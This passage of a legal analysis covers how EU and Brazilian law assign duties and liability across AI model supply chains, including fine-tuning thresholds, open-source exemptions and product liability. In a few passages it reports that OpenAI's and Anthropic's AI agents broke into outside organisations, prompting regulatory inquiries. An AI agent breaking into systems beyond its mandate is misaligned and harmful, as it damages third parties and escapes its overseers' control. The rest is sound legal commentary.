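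Under the exemption, application providers lose their right to the developer's documentation. The developer must still publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, including the model's capabilities and limitations. But application providers may be unable to find out how the developer selected its data or tested the model.

A model with public weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The licence may require credit to the author and include proportionate safety restrictions on especially dangerous uses. Licences that allow only research use, or that require a separate commercial agreement above a certain number of users, do not qualify. On this reading, Kimi K3 probably falls outside the exemption, because its licence requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.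 It is less clear whether Kimi K2.5 qualifies, because its licence only requires large users to display the model's name.

The developer must not monetise access to the model either. The Commission counts it as monetisation if a developer charges for commercial use, makes customers buy support before they can use the model, or offers the model only on its own website behind a fee or advertising. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the data is used only for the model's security. A developer can still sell optional services, such as support or a premium version, alongside weights that remain free to download and use. The rules on monetisation do not apply to dealings between very small companies.

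The Act separately exempts finished AI systems released as open source, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to transparency duties, as chatbots are.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act's preamble accepts that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when. According to the Commission, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification took more than one third of the computing used to train the original. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that this threshold applies only to downstream companies. When the original developer trains its own model further, it still has the same model and the same duties.

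A fine-tuner that does not know and cannot estimate how much computing the original model took uses a fixed threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ if it does not.

For many large language models, the guidelines estimate training computing as *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a fine-tuner's threshold would be a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If a medical software firm fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens, enough for 10,000 sample answers of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. To reach the threshold, the firm would need five trillion tokens, 500,000 times as many.

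If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, its threshold falls by a factor of 63, to about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which is still nearly 8,000 times what it used. A base developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore bring its fine-tuners under the Act at a lower level of computation, which seems hard to justify.

Composer 2 shows that a company can meet the test. Cursor's vice-president said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total computing, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the original model's, or nine times the threshold. If he counted computing as the guidelines do, Cursor is the provider of a general-purpose model when it sells Composer 2 in the EU.

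A fine-tuner that becomes a provider normally has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the base model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the fine-tuner takes on the full safety duties.

The main objection to the test is that computing is a poor measure of danger. Training a model on ten million tokens of medical text takes the same amount of computing whether the doses in it are right or wrong. Harmful failures can also result from a small training run. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the hypothetical example of a model that falsely accuses a law professor of misconduct because its fine-tuning data contained several news reports about similar accusations at the same institution. In another, a model gives harmful advice to someone in distress because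 the further training omitted psychological warning signs.

Hacker and Holweg would keep a computing threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification adds risks or makes existing ones worse. Duties would then grow with the extent of the change and the likely harm. They also want the base developer to test the original model and the fine-tuner to test the modified one in its intended setting. If someone keeps a copy of the original, investigators can run both versions to see which produces the harmful output. Teichmann suggests deciding when a fine-tuner becomes a provider by how far the model's behaviour has changed and whether the fine-tuner has adapted it for a high-risk use.

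The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, it says it wants most developers to be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It expects a modification of this size to involve a lot of new data and to change the model noticeably, which makes new documentation worthwhile. The threshold is a fraction of the computing used to train the original model, rather than a fixed number, because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computing for a larger model. A fixed number would therefore treat fine-tuners of large models more strictly for the same work.

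The Commission has a further reason for models with systemic risk. It thinks the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk, so the fine-tuner should assess it. This implies that the original developer should anticipate smaller modifications, including those that remove safeguards with little compute. That is a sensible way to fill the gap below the threshold for these models. The gap remains for models without systemic risk, because neither the developer nor a fine-tuner below the threshold has a duty to assess what the modified model might do.

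An advantage of the threshold is that a company can estimate the computing before it starts training, whereas experts may disagree about the consequences of a modification. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its criterion, and says that it may change its approach as the technology develops. The guidelines also do not bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice could still treat a dangerous modification below the threshold as a new model, because the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly.

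### Hosts and very large platforms

Weight repositories and social platforms have duties under another law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. It protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material that its users store, as long as the service does not know about the material or promptly removes or blocks it after finding out. Every host must give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis counts as knowledge, so a host that ignores it risks losing its protection. The host must give reasons when it removes something, but it has no general duty to monitor what users upload.

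These rules fit a weight repository fairly well, because it stores files that others supply. An uploaded adapter is harder to assess than an uploaded photograph, since the file itself contains no illegal image. But the definition of illegal content also includes information that is unlawful because of the activity it relates to, which might cover an adapter made specifically to generate sexual images of real people. An inference host produces the output itself, so it probably can't claim that it merely stored a customer's material.

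Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the Commission designates them as "very large". They must assess at least once a year how their service contributes to serious risks, including gender-based violence and the spread of illegal content, act to reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. If a very large platform has its own AI system, these assessments are also the starting point for supervising that system. X, for example, has Grok, which the Commission is investigating.

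### The 2026 amendments and current enforcement

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules took effect. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and postpones the rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready.

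| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market, 2 August 2027 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI; disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of outputs | 2 August 2026; for systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
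| Ban on systems for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 25 is among the postponed provisions. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply does not have to comply unless the provider significantly changes its design. Public authorities' systems are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

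The amendments also add a ban covering realistic sexual images of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system for making such images, or if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces them without significant technical modification. Which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, since an open-source release leaves it fewer ways to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

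A company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system also has a new obligation to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their models freely. The amendments add fines for breaching this duty. They do not explain how a firm that downloads a model can get a written agreement from a developer it has never contacted.

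Supervision depends on who made the model and who made the product built on it. The Commission's AI Office supervises all general-purpose models. It now also supervises most systems whose model and product come from the same corporate group, and AI systems that are part of very large platforms. For these systems, it can inspect premises, order companies to preserve records, and impose daily penalties. National authorities remain responsible for most products that one company builds on another's model.

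For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it received these powers.

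Some of the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that they came after the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations, and that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who had said in September that the Act was "fully enforced". That is true of the Commission's powers over new general-purpose models, but not of the whole Act, since the first high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

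The Office also has limited capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. The threat of withdrawal is also much weaker against an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Cases A and B under EU rules

In case A, the sexual image of a real woman, the inference host that runs the website commits the clearest breach. Its service turns photographs of real people into realistic sexual images, apparently without reliably checking that the people shown consent. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited putting such a system on the EU market, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or 35 million euros. The host must also mark the images as AI-generated. As in China, the rules are strictest for the company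 that offers the service.

The base developer has much lighter duties. The guidelines' sample calculation for an image model with one billion parameters comes to about 10²³ operations, so a model of that size may only just count as general-purpose. If it does, and the licence qualifies as open-source, the developer needs a copyright policy and a training summary, neither of which would have prevented the image. The ban probably doesn't apply to the developer, because the model needed fine-tuning before it produced this kind of material. It is also uncertain whether weights without an interface are an "AI system".

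The fine-tuner did more to cause the harm, but may have no duty under the Act because training an adapter takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The ban might apply if a court regards the adapter and the base model together as a system, but only if the fine-tuner supplied it in the course of a commercial activity. The user acted privately, so is not a deployer, but national criminal law may apply.

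The repository and the social platform have to act on a sufficiently clear report. The woman can easily point the platform to the image, but she may never learn which adapter produced it, so the repository may not receive a report from her. A very large platform should also have considered such images in its yearly risk assessment and taken measures against them before she complained.

In case B, the firm that sells the health chatbot is its provider. At present the AI Act requires the firm to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and to mark the chatbot's output, but not to test whether the doses are right. Medical device law may already require such testing. Software that recommends a dose for a particular patient is probably a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If so, it will be a high-risk AI system from 2 August 2028.

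The firm may try to avoid this by calling the chatbot a general information service. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the provider's instructions and advertising are central to deciding what a system is for. If a provider presents its product as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the product's purpose.

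The medical fine-tuner is very unlikely to be the provider of a new model, as the worked example showed, and the base developer may owe no documentation if its release qualifies as open-source. But once the high-risk rules apply, the fine-tuner, the base developer and the inference host will each have to agree in writing with the firm on what information and access they will provide. This would give the firm a right that the Chinese measures do not offer, and would help it trace the source of a wrong dose. The patient gets no money from these duties and has to rely on the EU's separate compensation rules.

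## European Union: compensation from any commercial maker in the chain

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. Someone injured by an AI product can claim compensation from the company that put its name on the product and from any company that supplied a defective part, such as the base model.

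The legislators argue mainly that a manufacturer knows how it built and tested its product, while an injured person sees only the result. The directive also leaves the liable companies to divide the loss among themselves. They are better placed to do this because the application provider chose its suppliers and can negotiate contracts with at least some of them.

### When and where the new rules apply

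The directive covers products that companies first supply or put into service in the EU from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier than in the original text. Products already on the market by then stay under the previous directive, from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software.

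An older product can come under the new rules if someone modifies it substantially, because the law then treats it as a new product. A chatbot launched in 2025 might count as substantially modified if its provider switches to a different model that makes it riskier. Weights published before the start date may stay under the old rules, but a company that builds them into a new product in 2027 will be liable under the new rules for their defects.

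A directive takes effect through national laws, and many of these are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm's late-summer survey of all 27 member states, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October. Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill on 4 December, according to digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), an Austrian software developer's blog.

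If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient in Madrid may still have a harder case than one in Budapest.

### Which layers count as manufacturers

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or puts their own name on it. The application provider is therefore a manufacturer even if it trained no model itself. A component is anything built into or connected with the product, including software and some digital services. A component's maker is liable if the component was defective and made the product defective.

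| Layer | Likely position under the directive | Main way to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Component manufacturer; full manufacturer of its own chatbot | Non-commercial open-source release, or proof that the defect came from the finished product's design |
| Fine-tuner | Component manufacturer, or manufacturer of a substantially modified product | Non-commercial open-source release, or proof that the defect lies in a part it did not affect |
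| Inference host | Possibly a component manufacturer, because the product cannot work without its service | Its own service worked properly |
| Application provider | Manufacturer | The product was not defective |
| Weight repository | At most a distributor | Naming a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a request |
| Platform | Usually none for the posts it carries | – |
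| Private user | None | – |

The test for a fine-tuner differs from the one under the AI Act. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and changes or increases the danger. The medical fine-tuning in the worked example above used a tiny fraction of the computing that would make the firm a provider under the AI Act, but it could still be a substantial modification if it led the model to recommend dangerous doses.

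This test applies only where product safety rules set no threshold of their own. A fine-tuner seems to have a weak argument that the Commission's computing threshold is such a rule, since it comes from non-binding guidelines about who is the provider of a general-purpose model. Even if a base developer foresaw the modification, the fine-tuner can still be liable as the maker of a defective component.

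To use the defence in the table, the fine-tuner must prove that its modification did not affect the defective part. This is hard with a model, because even a small adapter can alter any answer. The best evidence would probably come from running the original and modified versions side by side, as Hacker and Holweg propose.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires many foreign base developers to appoint a representative, who probably counts as an authorised representative for these claims. The Act's open-source exemption removes this duty, so it may deprive an injured person of someone to sue in Europe.

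### Proving a defect inside a model

The claimant still has to prove a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and whether it can continue to learn. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

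Under the directive, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that AI can make mistakes may affect what users should expect, but it does not excuse the maker of a medical chatbot that recommends dangerous doses. The directive is stricter on this point than the Hangzhou court, which counted the chatbot company's warnings in its favour in the hallucination case.

A manufacturer can avoid liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after it released the product, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Few developers could use the second defence for made-up answers, because language models are widely known to produce them. Finland excludes that defence altogether.

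The first defence is more useful to open-weight developers. A company remains liable for later defects in software it still controls, including a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A developer that runs its own model clearly has that control. A claimant could argue that an open-weight developer has it too, because the definition of control includes the ability to supply updates. The developer can reply that it cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and the preamble supports this reply for security updates.

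The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which can include documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include a duty under the AI Act.

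A further presumption, particularly useful in AI cases, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to use, which may conflict with the directive's ban on national deviations.

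The disclosure rules bind only the parties to the case. A patient who sues just the application provider cannot use the rules to obtain the base developer's training records, and the application provider may not have those records. This gives claimants a reason to sue several companies at once.

### Dividing the loss between the companies

Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A supplier is liable only if its own component was defective. National law determines how the companies divide the loss and who covers an insolvent company's share, so any of the arrangements in the earlier example of a loss of 100 is possible.

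No contract or licence can limit what an injured person may claim, so the "as is" clause in Kimi K2.5's licence has no effect on a stranger whom the software injures. A manufacturer can reduce its liability if the injured person was careless, but not because a third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw.

If a software maker has fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue, its customer can agree by contract not to claim contribution from it. A small medical fine-tuner could ask for such a clause when it supplies its model to a large health company. The patient could still sue the fine-tuner directly.

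### Free weights from a company that sells services

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a model this way is therefore not liable under the directive, and a non-profit usually is not either. A company that builds the student's model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects.

The exclusion can be expensive for the application provider. Suppose a patient's loss is 100, and a court attributes 60 to the base model and 40 to the application provider's work. If the base developer is a commercial manufacturer, the application provider can pay the patient 100 and claim 60 back. If the base developer falls under the exclusion, the application provider bears all 100, unless national fault law gives it a claim. The application provider therefore has good reason to test a free model carefully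 before using it.

Moonshot is a harder case because it publishes weights for free but also sells subscriptions and access to its models. The text offers some support for excluding such a company. The preamble describes supply as commercial when the developer receives a price, or personal data that it uses for more than security and similar purposes. Someone who downloads the weights may provide neither. Uploading software to an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. The exclusion also covers software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity, so a company could argue that a non-commercial release is enough, even if paid staff built the model. If selling any related service made a release commercial, the exclusion would protect few companies, even though the legislators wanted to avoid hampering innovation.

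However, the directive expressly states that supply can be commercial even when it is free. The preamble's examples include products supplied in a sponsoring campaign, and free weights can similarly advertise a paid service. The rule about repositories has an exception for uploads made in the course of a commercial activity. The Austrian blogger is unsure but also thinks the directive would cover a free tool on a company's website, because the business context matters more than the price.

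Weights alone may also not count as open-source software. The directive describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone can use, modify and redistribute. Kimi K2.5 came without its training code, and its licence places a condition on very large users. The AI Act has specific rules for models with public weights, but this directive does not mention such models.

The case for including companies like Moonshot seems stronger where the free weights and the paid service are the same model, because releasing the weights helps sell the service. The case is clearer still for Kimi K3, which has commercial terms for large hosts. A bank whose researchers publish a small model unrelated to its business would have a much better claim to the exclusion. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide which releases qualify for it.

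### Harms outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers only death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Claimants can also recover resulting financial losses, such as lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

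The directive does not cover purely economic loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own. Someone who is fined because a chatbot gave them the wrong tax deadline cannot claim under it, and neither can a company that loses a day's sales because of faulty code from Composer 2. It also does not cover humiliation without a medically recognised injury.

For these harms, people have to rely on other laws, mainly national fault liability, and the results vary. German law protects a general right of personality, so a person can recover money for a serious violation such as a fabricated sexual image. Recovering purely economic loss is much harder and usually requires a breach of a protective statute or intentional wrongdoing. French law has no closed list of protected interests and allows compensation for both kinds of harm if the claimant proves fault, damage and causation. The EU's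 data protection regulation also entitles people to compensation for unlawful use of their personal data, including for non-material harm.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such fault claims easier, arguing that national fault rules were ill suited to AI. Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive* quotes the Commission as saying that victims had to prove "a wrongful action or omission", which AI's opacity could make very difficult. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists the proposed remedies: a lighter burden of proof, court orders for evidence from AI providers and, in certain conditions, a presumption of causation. The proposal would not have introduced strict liability.

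The European Parliament suspended its work on the proposal until the AI Act was finished. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Axel Voss, the conservative steering the proposal through Parliament, warned of a "Wild West", but his political group supported the withdrawal in the internal market committee, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In December 2025 Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

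The dispute resumed in autumn 2026, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In a plenary debate on 22 October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants a liability law that also covers development and testing. Shortly before the debate, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, argued that the Act's fines may punish companies without compensating victims.

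Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover part of the problem. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari objected to more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese competitors, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

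Síkela's point is convincing for physical injuries, where the new Product Liability Directive gives victims more than the withdrawn proposal would have. It is much weaker for the incidents that revived the debate. A company cannot claim under the product rules when an AI agent damages its systems, and a model still in testing outside the EU has not reached the EU market. Reviving the old proposal would fill only part of this gap, because it would make fault easier to prove but leave national law to decide which harms deserve compensation. Virkkunen's worry about differences between countries therefore has some basis.

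### Cases A and B: whom to sue first

In case A, the sexual image of a real woman, most of the harm is to her dignity and privacy, so the directive does not apply unless she also suffers a medically recognised psychological injury. She would probably first report the image to the social platform, which can stop it spreading but brings her no money. For compensation, the best first defendant is the inference host that runs the website, if she can find it and enforce a judgment against it. She can rely on national personality rights and data protection law, since the host processed her photographs to make the image.

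If she had a medical diagnosis, she could also bring a product liability claim against the host, even though she never used its service. A product that lacks the safety the law requires is defective even if it works as intended, as the host might argue its service did. The EU's new ban on such systems would support her case. The user's misconduct would not reduce the host's liability to her.

She would sue the user at the same time if she could identify them, because the user's fault is the clearest, although a private individual may not be able to pay much. She would turn next to the fine-tuner, but they may be anonymous, and the directive excludes them if they shared the adapter freely as a hobby under an open licence. A claim against the repository would depend on national law and on what the repository knew. She would sue the base developer last, because its general image model may not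 have been defective when it published the weights.

The patient in case B has a much stronger claim, because the wrong dose caused a lasting physical injury. If the health chatbot came onto the market under the new rules, the patient would first sue the firm that sells it. As the manufacturer, that firm is liable for a defective model even if another company trained it.

The firm could argue that it supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not defective merely because its health column gave harmful advice. Unlike a printed column, a chatbot's answer comes from running software, and the new directive expressly treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The patient should therefore have the better argument, but no court has yet decided this question under the new rules.

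The medical fine-tuner is the natural second defendant, especially if the firm is small or poorly insured. If the fine-tuning introduced the wrong dose, the patient could recover the whole loss from the fine-tuner. The patient might also sue the base developer if it released the model commercially and there are signs that the original model already gave the dangerous dose. The inference host would come last because it is liable only if its own service was defective, for example if it ran a compressed copy of the model that gave worse answers.

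The patient may not know at first who made the model, but the three-year period for suing a company begins only when the patient knows, or should know, of the injury, the defect and that company's identity. An overall limit also applies, of ten years from the product's release, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. A base developer whose name the firm left out of its product can therefore face a claim years after the patient took the medicine.

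## Brazil: suppliers answer together to the consumer

Under Brazil's 1990 Consumer Defence Code, someone injured by an AI product can claim compensation for the whole loss from any supplier whose work caused it. The Code's definition of a product includes immaterial goods, and its definition of a supplier includes foreign companies. Congress has been considering an AI law, Bill 2338/2023, which would add duties that apply before harm occurs and leave the rules on compensation largely as they are.

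### Strict liability along the supply chain

The opening paragraph of Article 12 of the Code makes manufacturers and importers liable without fault for defects in a product's design, production or presentation, and for inadequate information about its risks (quoted in Mulholland, 2026, *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*). Article 14 applies the same rule to services. A patient in Brazil could therefore still rely on strict liability if a court classified a chatbot as a service, as the Hangzhou court did.

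Everyone responsible for causing the damage is jointly and severally liable. If a component caused the damage, Article 25 makes both the component's maker and the company that built it into the product liable for the full amount. A base model inside a chatbot seems to be such a component. As in the EU, suppliers cannot exclude their liability to an injured consumer by contract or licence.

The company that pays can claim contribution from the others according to each one's part in causing the harm. If one of them is insolvent, the Civil Code's general rule divides its share equally among the rest. In the earlier example of a loss of 100, the insolvent fine-tuner owed 50, the inference host 30 and the application provider 20. The host and the application provider would each take on 25 of the fine-tuner's share, bringing their totals to 55 and 45. Under a proportional rule, they would bear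 60 and 40.

A consumer is anyone who acquires or uses a product or service as its final recipient. A patient who asks a chatbot about a dose qualifies, but a software firm that buys access to a model to build its own product usually does not. Article 17 extends protection to all victims of a defective product or service, including bystanders. Courts have applied it to people on the ground when an aircraft crashed and to people whose names fraudsters used to open bank accounts.

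A supplier avoids liability if it proves that it did not put the product on the market, that the product had no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely at fault. Under the EU directive the claimant normally has to prove the defect, whereas in Brazil the supplier has to disprove it. The Brazilian claimant still has to prove the damage and its link to the product, but a judge may shift that burden to the supplier too if the claim is plausible or the consumer is at a disadvantage.

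Brazilian courts read the defences narrowly. In 2011 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law, held banks strictly liable for accounts that fraudsters had opened with false documents, because such fraud is a risk of the banking business. By the same reasoning, the operator of an image generator would find it hard to blame its users for misuse that the service makes easy. In 2020 the court held a drug manufacturer liable to a patient who had become a compulsive gambler while taking its Parkinson's medicine. The court rejected the defence that the manufacturer could not have known of the side effect when the medicine went on sale. A developer would therefore struggle to excuse a model's harmful answer as unforeseeable.

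The Code also covers humiliation and purely financial loss, neither of which is enough for a claim under the EU directive. It has no exemption for open-source software. A hobbyist who uploads one adapter is probably not a supplier, because the Code applies to people who regularly make or distribute products. A company like Moonshot has a weaker argument that it falls outside the Code. Courts have applied the Code to free online services that earn money indirectly, for instance from advertising, and they could treat free weights that attract customers to a paid service the same way.

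Outside consumer cases, the Civil Code generally requires fault, although it imposes strict liability for activities that are inherently risky to others. In a case Mulholland describes, a professional announcer sued the retailers' association of a São Paulo shopping centre for using his voice in an advertising campaign without permission. The association had made the campaign with Microsoft's Azure software. The trial court dismissed the claim, holding that proof that AI had generated the voice was enough to clear the association.

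The São Paulo Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 31 October 2024 and ordered experts to compare the voices. It held that a company using a commercial AI tool still has a duty of care towards people whose voices or images may appear in the output. Mulholland points out that a victim can rarely prove by ordinary means that a recording of their voice was in the training data. The comparison partly avoids this problem because it focuses on how similar the output is to the announcer's voice. The comparison would not show whether Microsoft or the association was more to blame.

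### Platforms, posts and children

A platform's liability for what its users post falls under separate rules. Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet law of 2014, a platform was generally liable for a post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Article 21 made an exception for private nude or sexual images published without consent, which a platform had to take down once the victim notified it. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's constitutional court, held Article 19 partly unconstitutional because it gave fundamental rights too little protection. The court set new rules that apply until Congress passes its own.

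| Kind of content | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other crimes against honour | If it disobeys a court order, though it may also remove the post after a notice |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts; accounts reported as fake | If it fails to act after a notice |
| Paid advertisements, paid promotion and networks of bots | Presumed liable without a notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
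| Listed serious crimes, including terrorism, incitement to suicide, sexual abuse of children and crimes against women because of their sex | Without a notice, if it systematically fails to prevent or remove such content |

A single post about one of the listed crimes does not prove a systematic failure, so the notice rule applies to it. The court also said none of these rules creates strict liability. Treating paid content more strictly is reasonable because a platform that takes money to promote a post can check it first.

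These rules concern third-party content, so, like the EU's Digital Services Act, they probably do not protect an inference host that generates an image or a firm whose chatbot writes an answer. The court's rule on bot networks mentions chatbots, but it appears to concern automated accounts that spread posts, not a chatbot's replies to its own users.

Since March 2026, the Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents has imposed further duties on companies whose AI services children use. It applies to any online product or service aimed at minors or likely to attract them, wherever the company is based, and can easily cover a general-purpose chatbot. The provider must build in protection against content such as sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm, offer tools for parents, and reliably check users' ages before showing them material forbidden to minors. The data protection authority,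 ANPD, enforces the statute and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per breach. These duties fall mostly on application providers, because a developer that only publishes model weights will seldom offer anything children are likely to use.

### What Bill 2338/2023 would add

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, must deliver an opinion before the deputies vote. In December 2025, a coalition of civil society groups was already asking him to publish his text, according to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025).

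He was still drafting it the following June, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the rapporteur on 25 August. The bill was then still awaiting his opinion, and its liability articles were those the Senate had passed.

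*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) analyses the bill that a Senate committee approved on 5 December 2024. The full Senate adopted it five days later with one article reworded. The bill defines three roles for companies in the chain, and one company may have more than one role.

| Role in the bill | Definition | Likely layers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
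| Developer | Develops an AI system, or commissions one, to market it or use it in a service under its own name, whether or not it charges | Base developer, fine-tuner, many application providers | Assess the impact of high-risk systems; extra duties for general-purpose and generative AI |
| Distributor | Makes a system available for others to deploy | Resellers, perhaps weight repositories | Support compliance and check for it |
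| Deployer (*aplicador*) | Uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, which includes configuring and maintaining it | Application provider, business customer | Assess the impact of high-risk systems; explain decisions and allow human review |

The bill excludes services that only store or transport data, so a company that only hosts model weights for download could argue that it has no duties under the bill, but a company that runs the model on its servers could not.

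The main preventive duty is to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights. Developers and deployers share this duty according to their part in the chain. Either may request the information it needs from the other companies, subject to trade secret protection. This would help an application provider that knows little about the model in its product, but downloaded weights raise the same difficulty as under the EU's rule on written agreements.

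Like the EU's AI Act, the bill places more duties on riskier systems, but it makes the first step, assessing a system's risk, generally voluntary. CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, called this contradictory in a 2026 technical note and recommended a simple compulsory check. The ANPD would coordinate enforcement with existing sector regulators, such as Anvisa for health.

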